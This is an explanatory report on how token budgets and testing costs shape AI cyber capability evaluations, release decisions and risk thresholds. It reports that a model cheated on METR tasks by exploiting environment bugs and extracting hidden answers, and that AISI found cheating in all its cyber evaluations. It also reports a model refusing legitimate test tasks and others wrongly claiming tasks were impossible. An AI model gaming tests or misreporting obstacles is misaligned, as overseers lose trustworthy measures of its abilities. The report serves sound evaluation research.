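# How the cost of testing AI models for cyber capability affects release, economic value and risk thresholds

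## What a cyber capability test measures, and which decisions depend on it

A cyber capability test measures how well an AI model can attack computer systems, for example by finding a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits it, or moving from one machine to another inside a company network. It is a kind of capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do rather than what it tends to do or what its developer allows. AI companies test their own models before release. Outside bodies also test them, including the UK government's AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular.

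The AI Security Institute began testing in 2023 by asking chatbots questions, and has since moved to exercises in which a model must break into a system by itself. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the best models of two years earlier could barely finish beginners' tasks, and no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time. Models that can work productively for longer are more expensive to test, and the tester has to decide when to stop them. That choice affects the score, which companies, customers and governments act on.

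### One run, step by step

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold, which is software that carries out the model's instructions and returns the results. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, a 2026 paper, describes a language-model agent as a model combined with its scaffold. Cyber tests evaluate agents, so a poor scaffold can lower a good model's score.

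A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) covers 6,390 runs, in which nine models each attempted 71 tasks ten times. Every run began with a message describing the agent's role and tools, followed by the task. In a sample task the institute wrote to illustrate the format, the agent must retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag, from a service on a remote machine. The agent cannot log in to the machine, but it has the service's source code and can connect to the service over the network.

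The agents in that study had five tools: a command line, a Python interpreter, two programs for taking compiled software apart, and one for submitting the flag. The model wrote out its reasoning and called a tool, the scaffold ran the tool and returned its output, and the model used the output to choose its next step. This loop continued until the agent submitted the correct flag, filled its context window (the most text it can take in at once) or used up 2.5 million tokens.

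A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, often a short word or part of a longer one, and developers meter and price the use of their models by it. Long runs consume tokens faster than one might expect, because the scaffold feeds the earlier messages back to the model at every turn. Suppose that each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the record. After 100 turns the record holds 100,000 tokens, but the model has by then read about five million. If the tester counts everything the model reads, a limit of 2.5 million tokens would end this run near turn 70, and doubling the limit would buy only some 30 turns more. (Scaffolds that shorten the record as they go can stretch the limit further.)

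The limit of 2.5 million tokens is an example of a test budget, which caps the tokens, turns, time or money for one attempt at one task. It therefore also caps inference compute, the computation a model uses while working rather than during training. Testers set budgets to keep tests affordable and to make results comparable between models. Until recently, these caps had little effect on results because most models got stuck early and usually still failed when given a larger budget.

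### Tasks and scores

The exercise with the "victim" machine is a capture-the-flag task, a format that comes from hacking competitions. The agent might have to find a leaked password, spot the insecure code and write an exploit before it can read the secret string, called the flag. Such tasks are easy to score because a program only has to compare the submitted string with the right one. However, they test skills in isolation, whereas a real intrusion combines dozens of steps across many machines.

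A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model must carry out an attack of many steps. "The Last Ones", built by the AI Security Institute, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and 22 steps on average. A range thus gives some credit for partial progress, which a test with a single flag does not.

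Evaluators can summarize a model's results on tasks of different lengths as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in the institute's collection. The model's horizon would be longer at a 50% success rate, and might be longer still with a larger token budget. The human times are also uncertain, because the institute timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The institute keeps the token budget low so that it can compare models over time, and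 accepts that this understates what the newest models can do. Without the cap, those models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon.

All of these scores also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, software and budget. For example, testers can give an agent that had only a command line a program for reverse-engineering compiled software, or reword a prompt that makes the model give up early.

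### Why a failure is harder to read than a success

A model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can do at least that much, but one that fails may lack the skill, or the tester may have stopped it too soon. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write that a success sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but no number of failures sets an upper bound, because better tools or further training might let the model succeed.

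Let *p*(*b*) be the probability that a run succeeds within a test budget *b*. If a larger budget only means that the tester stops the same agent later, then every run that succeeds within *b* also succeeds within any larger budget, so *p*(*b*) cannot fall as *b* grows. A plot of success rate against budget is a capability curve, and an ordinary test score is one point on it. A score of zero is equally consistent with a curve that stays at zero and one that starts to rise just past the budget tested. The second possibility is a practical concern because the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports, from joint work with Irregular, that recent models make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

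Testing with too few attempts can also understate a model's capability. If a model's true success rate on a task is 20%, the chance that ten independent runs all fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. An attacker who can make a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Some failed runs don't measure a model's skill. The AI Security Institute reviewed its 6,390 records and found that one model had refused the task in at least 30% of its runs. In those runs it sent variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", typically through the tool for submitting flags, until the run ended. The pass rate counted these refusals as failed hacking attempts. Three other models often stopped calling tools and wrote long messages explaining why the task was impossible, which also used up tokens. A model can also fail because the task is broken, so the Institute encourages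 testers using its *Inspect Cyber* software package to verify that each task has a solution.

A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview that the AI Security Institute tested could not complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range, so its failure revealed almost nothing about its skill with industrial systems. In May 2026, the institute reported that a newer version had completed the range in three of ten attempts. This does not prove that the earlier version could have done it, but it shows that a reassuring result can soon become outdated.

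The problem is older than these models. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws in one category of the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Barnett and Thiergart recount that with a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, and no retraining, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

Successes also need checking, because a model may have seen the test problems in training or may cheat. METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and in one task extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) put the model's 50% time horizon at about 11 hours if such runs counted as failures and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and regarded neither figure as a robust measurement. Even when a model does not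 cheat, its success is evidence only about the conditions tested. The institute's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing one shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network once it is inside, but not whether it could attack a well-defended one.

Barnett and Thiergart think that more thorough testing cannot remove the basic limit on what a failed test can show, but that the problem is smaller for misuse by humans. There the tester needs to find only what a plausible attacker could get out of the model, not everything it could ever do. If the tester has more money and better tools than an amateur, and a version of the model without safety training, then the tester's failure is decent evidence that the amateur would fail too. It is much weaker evidence about a state with a large budget. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation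 Safety Evaluations*, a 2025 paper, recommends that decision-makers treat results as lower bounds and keep a conservative safety margin above them. That seems right, but it leaves open how wide the margin should be, and a test at one budget gives little help with that.

### The decisions, and two ways to get them wrong

The most immediate decision is whether to release a model and, if so, whether to offer it to everyone, to paying customers, or only to vetted organisations that defend computer systems. Cyber test results weigh heavily in this decision because attackers and defenders can both use a released model.

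Test results are also used to estimate what a model is worth, both to a company checking its own software and to a criminal trying to break into someone else's. A useful figure for either is the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. If twenty runs cost $10 each and four succeed, the cost per success is $50. If the tester stops every run before any succeeds, the figure has no finite value, and the model looks commercially useless for a task it might do at low cost if allowed to run longer.

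Finally, someone must decide whether the model crosses a threshold set by a company policy or a law. Most of these are capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or limits release. A company might, for instance, restrict access to any model that can take over a simulated corporate network without help. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR judged that the model did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's policy, but it had to rely on other benchmark scores and the general trend because its own measurement was so uncertain. The token budget can matter as much as cheating did in that case. The AI Security Institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a difference that could move it across a threshold.

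A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. A capability test alone cannot show whether a model exceeds it, because one also needs to know how much harm already occurs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites an estimate of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This uncertainty makes a limit on added harm hard to apply. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds.

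These decisions can go wrong in two ways. The first is a missed capability, a dangerous ability that the model has but the test did not show. The developer releases the model with weak safeguards, attackers discover the ability, and most of the damage falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as a hospital whose files criminals encrypt or customers whose data they sell. The developer may face lawsuits or damage to its reputation, but Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create.

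The opposite error is an unnecessary restriction, where a developer or regulator holds back a model that was safe to release, or releases it with safeguards so strict that it refuses legitimate work. The developer loses revenue, and Bengio and colleagues warn that defenders lose a tool, because a request for help finding a flaw looks much the same whether the person wants to repair it or exploit it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives an example of what defenders could lose. After an intrusion in July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days.

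A small test budget biases scores downwards, which can lead a developer to miss capabilities. It can also lead to unnecessary restrictions. A developer who knows that a test was limited may add a wide safety margin to compensate, and may then restrict a model that a longer test would have shown to be well below the threshold.

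## What theory says about how much testing is worth paying for

More testing can reduce both kinds of error, but beyond some point the extra accuracy is not worth the money. Decision theory locates that point using the value of information, which is the amount by which a piece of evidence lowers the expected loss from a decision. Evidence lowers that loss only by changing what someone does, so if the developer would make the same choice whatever the result, even a very accurate test has no value for that choice. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* similarly recommends that evaluators start from the decision the results will inform and design the tests around it.

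### A worked example

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous, meaning that criminals could use it for attacks they could not otherwise carry out. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause $500 million of damage. Restricting the model to vetted customers would cost $40 million and prevent all of that damage. The tests give no false positives, so a safe model always passes. For now, the developer bears every cost itself. These numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates for a real model.

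Without a test, releasing the model has an expected loss of $100 million (20% × $500 million), while restricting it costs $40 million, so the developer should restrict it. The developer should release it only if new evidence brings the chance of danger below 8%, the point at which the expected damage equals the cost of restriction.

Now suppose that a cheap test catches 50% of dangerous models. The model has a 10% chance of failing it. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to about 11%, which is still above 8%. The developer should therefore restrict the model whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. If the developer instead treats a pass as clearance and releases the model, its expected loss is $4 million from restricting a model that fails (10% × $40 million) plus $50 million from releasing a dangerous one that passes (10% × $500 million). The total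 of $54 million is $14 million more than the loss from restricting the model without testing.

If a test catches 95% of dangerous models, a model that passes has only about a 1% chance of being dangerous, so the developer can release it. The developer's expected loss with this test is 19% × $40 million + 1% × $500 million = $12.6 million. That is $27.4 million less than the loss without a test, so the developer should pay up to that amount for it.

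For any detection rate *s*, the expected loss from following the test is 100 − 92*s*, in millions of dollars. This falls below $40 million only when *s* exceeds about 65%. Up to that rate the test is worth nothing, and beyond it each percentage point is worth $0.92 million, up to $32 million for a perfect test. So even if a little spending on testing yields nothing useful, spending more may still be worthwhile. For example, if $1 million bought a detection rate of 50% and $6 million bought 95%, spending $1 million would save nothing, but spending $6 million would save $27.4 million.

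### Who gains from the test

Suppose now that the developer bears only a tenth of the damage and outsiders bear the rest, but the developer still bears the full cost of restriction. Unguarded release of a dangerous model now costs the developer $50 million. Without a test, the developer will release the model, because its expected cost from doing so is $10 million, well below the $40 million cost of restriction.

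The 95% test would reduce the developer's expected cost from $10 million to $8.1 million, so it is worth $1.9 million to the developer. It would reduce the total loss to everyone from $100 million to $12.6 million, a saving of $87.4 million. If the test cost $2 million, the developer would refuse to pay for it.

The gap also affects how thorough the testing is. The 50% test is worth $1 million to this developer and upgrading to 95% adds only $0.9 million, so a company in this position might sensibly buy just a cheap test. The upgrade is worth $41.4 million to society.

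Even so, the cheap test helps here by reducing the total loss from $100 million to $54 million. The same test was useless at best for a developer that would otherwise have restricted the model. Whether a weak test helps depends on what the developer would do without it. A regulator that asks for "some testing" may therefore reduce losses at careless companies but give careful ones a reason to loosen their restrictions.

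Either of two small changes would make even the 95% test worthless to the developer. If the developer bore less than 8% of the harm, releasing a model it knew to be dangerous would cost it less than the $40 million that restriction would, so it would go ahead even after a failed test. If instead 10% of safe models failed the test, a model that failed would have a 70% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it would cost the developer an expected $35 million, still less than restriction, so the developer would ignore the result. If someone did act on the results, these false alarms would reduce the test's benefit to society by only $3.2 million.

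This gives little reason to expect developers to pay for thorough tests voluntarily. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised panels on AI and cyber risk, which repeatedly raised the related problem that incentives and liability rules often favour letting risk build up. Governments could make developers liable for more of the harm. In the example, a developer that bore 40% of the damage would value the 95% test at $30.4 million. Governments could also require a stated standard of testing, or pay for tests themselves, as the UK does through the AI Security Institute. Insurers and large customers have some reason to pay too, because they bear part of the damage.

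The example may also exaggerate the gap. Developers value their reputations, and they can learn from a cyber test what their product is worth. If restriction did much harm to defenders, society would also want less of it than the example implies.

### How a set of tests misses a dangerous model

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) derives the detection rates, which have so far been assumed, from the quality of a set of tests. It places danger on a single scale, *y*, where *y*ₜ is the true level of a model at time *t*. Each test probes one level of danger, and a test for a level above the model's true one always comes out negative. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high.

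The quality of the tests enters through a "test sensitivity" function, *r*(*y*), which is the rate at which the tests detect danger near level *y*, ignoring all tests above that level. Over a narrow stretch of the scale, the chance of detection is roughly *r*(*y*) times the width of the stretch. For the estimate to come out at ŷ or lower, the tests must miss the danger in every stretch between ŷ and the true level. Multiplying together the chances of missing it in each stretch gives

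*F*(ŷ) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from ŷ up to *y*ₜ.

*F*(ŷ) is the probability that the estimate is no higher than ŷ. If the sensitivity has the same value *k* everywhere, the formula becomes exp(−*k*(*y*ₜ − ŷ)), and for a highly capable model the average shortfall is close to 1/*k*. Doubling the sensitivity then halves the shortfall. (The paper describes this bias as positive, but its formula subtracts the true level from the expected estimate and gives a negative number. The estimates are too low.)

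The same formula gives the chance that testing misses a crossed threshold. In an illustration by Bova and colleagues, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and one testing programme is four times as sensitive as the other. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. With the weaker programme, a model at level 10 has about an 8% chance (exp(−0.5 × 5)) of being judged below the threshold.

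They then let the sensitivity of both programmes fall to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators couldn't afford to build harder tests. The stronger programme now misses the model with probability exp(−2 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), about 9%, and the weaker one with probability exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4), about 41%. Almost all the protection comes from testing between levels 5 and 6, where only the stronger programme tests well. In the worked example, a 91% detection rate would be worth about $24 million to a developer that bears all the harm. A 59% rate is below the break-even point and would be worth nothing.

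Models that have only just crossed the threshold are much harder to detect. At level 5.5, the stronger programme misses 37% of models and the weaker one misses 78%. If danger rises by one unit per period and both programmes keep their sensitivity across the whole scale, the average delay before detection is half a period with the stronger programme and one and a half periods with the weaker one. A release decision usually concerns a model slightly more capable than the last one, so these borderline cases may matter more than the model at level 10.

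Evaluators with limited money also have to choose where on the scale to test. They may miss a model crossing the threshold if they test mostly below it, and the crossing may surprise them if they test mostly above it, because they will have a poor view of the trend. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. They also find that starting late is expensive, since evaluators must then build the same tests in less time and with less knowledge of how quickly danger is growing.

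Competition can make the problem worse. In one simulation, developers invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back as the rewards for early release grow. The early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, but once models become too capable for those tests to measure, the bias jumps just past the danger threshold. So a long record of accurate estimates is poor evidence that the next one will be accurate, unless spending on tests has kept up with the models.

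A cap on tokens can cause the same kind of drop in sensitivity. If the more dangerous feats take longer, a low cap leaves *r*(*y*) close to zero above some level. Adding more tasks of the same length hardly helps, because the cap cuts them all short. An evaluator who treats twenty failures with this shared cause as twenty independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident that the model is safe.

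The model's numbers are illustrative. The paper reports that test sensitivities could not be worked out from the real evaluations it examined, which were by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation. It also acknowledges that the model's assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. One difficulty is false positives, such as successes through cheating.

Using a single scale of danger is perhaps a bigger problem for cyber tests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites an external analysis that put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, but its lead in finding flaws on a fixed budget was less clear. If the two skills advance separately, "the highest level detected" has no single meaning, and a thorough test of one skill provides little evidence about the other. The theoretical model is still useful for reasoning about where gaps in testing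 do the most damage, but its percentages are not reliable as forecasts.

### What a short budget does to early warning

Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, also accounts for cost. The paper uses data from METR's work on time horizons, which found that the length of task models could handle doubled about every seven months. Bova extends that trend from 2025 to 2030 and simulates testing the projected models every three months. He also uses the data to estimate how the cost of running a model grows with task length. After adjusting for failed runs, which tend to cost less, he finds that cost roughly doubles when the time a human needs for the task doubles.

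In this model, a full test covers the tasks that the AI system completes between 10% and 90% of the time. As AI systems improve, this range shifts towards longer tasks, and a full test becomes more expensive. If the budget can't cover a full test, the tester drops the hardest tasks first.

The cost of a task doubles each time its length doubles, so the longest tasks take most of the money. If *x* counts doublings of human time, testing tasks from *x* = *b* to *x* = *u* has a cost proportional to 2^*u* − 2^*b*. Suppose the full window runs from 15-minute tasks to 64-hour tasks, which is eight doublings. Half the budget pays for tasks up to about 32 hours, and a sixteenth pays for tasks up to about four hours, the middle of the window, where the model succeeds half the time. Stopping at four hours would save 94% of the cost but leave out the half of the range that contains the most demanding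 tasks.

How much this matters depends on how the tester turns results into an estimate. Bova compares two methods. The first is METR's logistic estimator, which fits an S-shaped curve of success against task length and reads the 50% time horizon off it. He sets the threshold at 2^20 seconds of human time, or roughly two weeks. (Copies that lose the superscript show this as "220 seconds".) The second is a weighted score, which adds up success rates and counts harder tasks more. He sees it as extending the usual practice of reporting the percentage of tasks solved, and sets its threshold at 62.5, roughly what a model at the two-week threshold would score on the full test.

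The logistic estimator detects the crossing at the right time even on a small budget, but the weighted score does so only when the budget is close to full. As the budget shrinks, the weighted score detects the crossing later, and in a growing share of simulations it doesn't detect it before 2030.

The two methods treat missing tasks differently. The logistic estimator uses the known difficulty of each remaining task. If success is already falling as tasks lengthen from one hour to four, the fitted curve shows roughly where it will reach 50%, so the tester need not run the longest tasks. With the weighted score, the same model scores lower because it loses the points it might have earned on each missing task, while the threshold stays at 62.5. The model must then improve more to reach the threshold, and cannot reach it at all if too few tasks remain.

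This is a good argument for recording how long each task takes a human, but the simulation favours the logistic method because Bova generates the results from a logistic curve and then fits one to them. He also gives every model the same slope, although he found that slopes varied a good deal in the real data. Extrapolation would mislead if a real model did well on tasks up to four hours and then failed abruptly, or if it kept succeeding on longer tasks than the curve predicts. The method also needs some failures, and the newest models fail too rarely unless the tester caps their tokens.

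Bova's model does not account for the token cap. His tester saves money by omitting tasks but lets the AI model finish the ones that remain. Cutting runs short instead turns some would-be successes into failures, mostly on longer tasks, so the estimated horizon comes out too short. The logistic estimator cannot correct for this because it counts a run cut short by the cap as an ordinary failure. This suggests that a tester with little money should run fewer tasks with a generous limit on each, provided that the sample is still large enough to fit a curve. Bova lists the effect of research time on elicitation as future work.

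### What a missed cyber capability might cost

The value of the test in the worked example depends heavily on the assumed harm of $500 million. Published estimates of harm vary widely, including estimates of what cybercrime costs today. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) surveyed 27 sources, whose figures ran from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Its own estimate, the roughly $500 billion mentioned earlier, combines about $200 billion of losses to individuals, $200 billion of losses and response costs to businesses, and $100 billion of extra spending on defence.

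Much of the spread comes from what each source counts. US victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, but many victims never report. At the high end, Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) repeats the company's prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025, which includes lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and reputational damage. Lukosiute and colleagues left out the last two because they are hard to measure, and warn that many headline figures from security vendors may be too high, since large numbers bring publicity.

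With a baseline of $500 billion, AI would need to increase cybercrime by only 0.2% to add $1 billion of harm a year, 2% to add $10 billion, and 20% to add $100 billion. The uncertainty in the baseline is far larger than most of these increases. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too poor to show AI's effect directly, even after the fact. This further weakens the incentive to test, because a developer that missed a capability might never learn how much harm the mistake caused, and victims would struggle to prove it.

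*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates added harm by multiplying the number of attacks by their chance of success and the harm from each success. It finds that keeping added harm below $1 billion a year would require a developer to reduce effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service would allow. This implies that publicly releasing a model at about the level of Mythos Preview would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. The paper describes its inputs as its authors' own priors, so the $67 billion figure has little independent evidence behind it.

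The most detailed estimate concerns computer worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) examine worms that destroy or encrypt data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya, which they think caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage in 2017. The main obstacle to building such a worm is developing an "elite exploit", one that works against widely used software, needs no action by the user and gives the attacker extensive control. Halstead and Righetti asked security experts and forecasters with strong track records what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop one within three months.

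Their risk model puts the added damage from the first major worm at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Under that assumption, the median expert put the chance of at least one $10 billion worm in 2026 at 41%, about three and a half times the figure without it. The median forecaster put it at 15%, three times the figure without it. If every such worm did exactly $10 billion of damage, the added expected harm would be about $3 billion based on the expert figures and $1 billion based on the forecaster figures.

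Halstead and Righetti advise readers to treat the results as order-of-magnitude estimates. Each wave of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and the 90% intervals from the risk model span a factor of ten to a hundred. The survey also ended in January 2026, before Mythos Preview made earlier forecasts of exploit-writing look too slow.

Their scenario assumes that anyone can download the model and use it without safeguards, so it overstates the harm from missing a capability in a model that the developer still controls. In that case, the loss is the extra harm done until someone discovers the capability and acts, or until attackers could get it elsewhere. If the extra harm is $5 billion a year and the developer notices after three months, the mistake costs about $1.25 billion. Halstead and Righetti think that releasing more capable models would raise the risk of worms in the first weeks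 and months, while users are still installing patches. The longer-term effect is less clear, because software developers can use the same AI to fix their products before selling them.

The expected cost of larger disasters is even harder to estimate. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack would have to cut off power to around 100 million people for about a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far, and the report finds no single narrow technical obstacle that AI might remove. The scenario therefore looks less likely than a destructive worm, but a test of one skill would also give little warning of it. More generally, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts cannot assign probabilities to disasters they haven't thought of, and that they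 tend to base their lists of possible disasters on past events.

Asking more experts doesn't obviously narrow the range. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyber harm and asked nine experts to estimate the effect of AI in one of them, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized businesses. They also used a language model to simulate several experts. The human estimates of added risk could be more than ten times the simulated ones. The human experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and less about probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

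Their method has another weakness that affects test budgets. It starts from the hardest benchmark task that an AI agent can complete in a single attempt, and a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), states that the results depend on the accuracy of such tests. A test that is too short therefore lowers the estimate of harm as well as the chance of detection. A developer who used that low estimate to decide whether to test further would undervalue the testing that might correct it.

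People also disagree about whether it makes sense to estimate total harm from its parts. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the LessWrong forum, one commenter objected that attacks would multiply if they became very profitable, while defenders would respond to heavy losses by improving their defences. The commenter would rather ask experts directly about total damage. Halstead and Righetti used both methods and got answers of broadly the same order of magnitude. This is some reassurance about estimating from parts, although much of the agreement may have arisen because the respondents had all read the same draft report.

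Developers rarely put a dollar figure on the harm they are trying to prevent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found an exception in xAI's framework, which defined a catastrophic event as one causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The paper also proposes a probabilistic method for setting risk thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop paper from September 2026, lists that method and the scenario models of Murray and colleagues as current proposals.

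How much a test is worth depends on the estimated damage from releasing a dangerous model. The table varies only this estimate. It assumes the developer bears all the harm and otherwise keeps the assumptions of the worked example.

| Harm from releasing a dangerous model | Best choice without a test | Detection rate needed before a test has value | Value of a test that catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
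| $100 million | Release | Any | $11.4 million |
| $500 million | Restrict | 65% | $27.4 million |
| $1 billion | Restrict | 83% | $22.4 million |
| $3 billion | Restrict | 95% | $2.4 million |
| $10 billion | Restrict | 98% | Nothing |

Once restriction becomes the obvious choice, the value of the 95% test falls as the stakes rise. When the harm exceeds about $3.2 billion, the 1% chance of releasing a dangerous model by mistake costs more than the test saves, so the developer needs a better test or a cheaper form of restriction. For a developer that would otherwise release the model, however, even a mediocre test becomes more useful to society as the harm grows.

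When the harm is uncertain, a decision-maker who wants to minimise expected loss should use the average harm, which a small chance of a very large loss can dominate. Suppose the harm has a 90% chance of being $100 million and a 10% chance of being $10 billion. The median of $100 million would favour release without a test, but the average of $1.09 billion favours restriction unless a test can catch about 85% of dangerous models. The human estimates that Murray and colleagues collected are skewed in the same way, with an average above the middle half of the results. A developer that plans for the typical outcome would therefore test too little, even if it expected to pay for all the damage.

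## What happens to cyber scores when the test budget is raised

The examples in the previous section assumed a rate at which tests miss dangerous models. Testers can find out how many such misses are due to too small a test budget by giving the same models the same tasks with a much higher budget cap and recording when each run succeeds. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular did this with hacking tasks and published the results in March 2026.

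Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, 20 times the cap it uses for time horizons. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Runs this long overflow a model's context window, so AISI added a compaction tool, which shortens the record of earlier work to let the model continue. Irregular took a similar approach.

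Success rates kept rising with the budget, and newer models gained more than older ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Each further point therefore takes more tokens than the last. In AISI's hypothetical example, the success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which is about 5.4 points per doubling. Adding about 5.4 more points would take another 50 million tokens.

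AISI and Irregular consider their samples large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely. They could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffolds, although models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used a long run. The 8% figure also depends on the choice of tasks, and a set with more long tasks would probably show more late successes.

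### Reading a capability curve

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to seven benchmarks and 12 models. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, attempting each task five times with feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct and five times without. For cybersecurity, they reused AISI's data from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five models on The Last Ones, the 32-step range. Their cyber results therefore aren't an independent check on AISI's.

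They build their capability curves by recording, for each run, how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score. On a pass-or-fail task, the height of the curve at *t* tokens is the share of runs that had succeeded by then. One set of long runs therefore also gives the score at every smaller budget, provided the models would not have worked differently under a tighter limit.

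To judge whether a curve is still rising when the test ends, McFadyen and colleagues calculate its slope at the cap:

*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here *y* is the score in percentage points, and *g* is the gain from the last doubling of the budget, converted to points per tenfold increase. They call growth weak if *g* is below 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a model counts as still improving if the last doubling added at least 0.3 points.

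All ten models passed this test on the capture-the-flag tasks, where the cap was 50 million tokens. The test is easy to pass, because a model needs only two successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens across its 355 runs (71 tasks, five runs each). The result shows that none of the ten had clearly stopped improving, but some may have had little left to gain.

Readers often can't tell where a published score lies on such a curve. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources, including developers' own model documentation and public leaderboards, that report results on the five non-cyber benchmarks. Of these, 42 did not state a token limit.

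AISI's cyber data have another weakness, because the models always received feedback on whether a submitted answer was right. A real attacker can often see that an exploit has worked, but may not know whether a stolen password is the one that matters, and a wrong guess might set off an alarm. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback and only 9 without it. On TerminalBench, which tests work at a command line and is closer to hacking, they added 12 points with feedback and 8 without, and feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success. Feedback may therefore explain only a small part of the gains on cyber tasks, but this can't be checked because AISI collected no cyber data without it.

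Some late successes may also come from cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A longer run gives a model more time to find a shortcut as well as to solve the task, so testers need to check late successes with particular care.

However, McFadyen and colleagues used a single simple scaffold and no benchmark-specific methods. They regard their results as a lower bound on what a larger budget can achieve, since a well-resourced attacker could build something better.

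### Where extra tokens bought little

A larger budget does not raise scores on every benchmark. The table shows how much the average score rose in the main experiment when McFadyen and colleagues raised each benchmark's budget from its usual level (or the top of the usual range) to their own cap. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget | Cap | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
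|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

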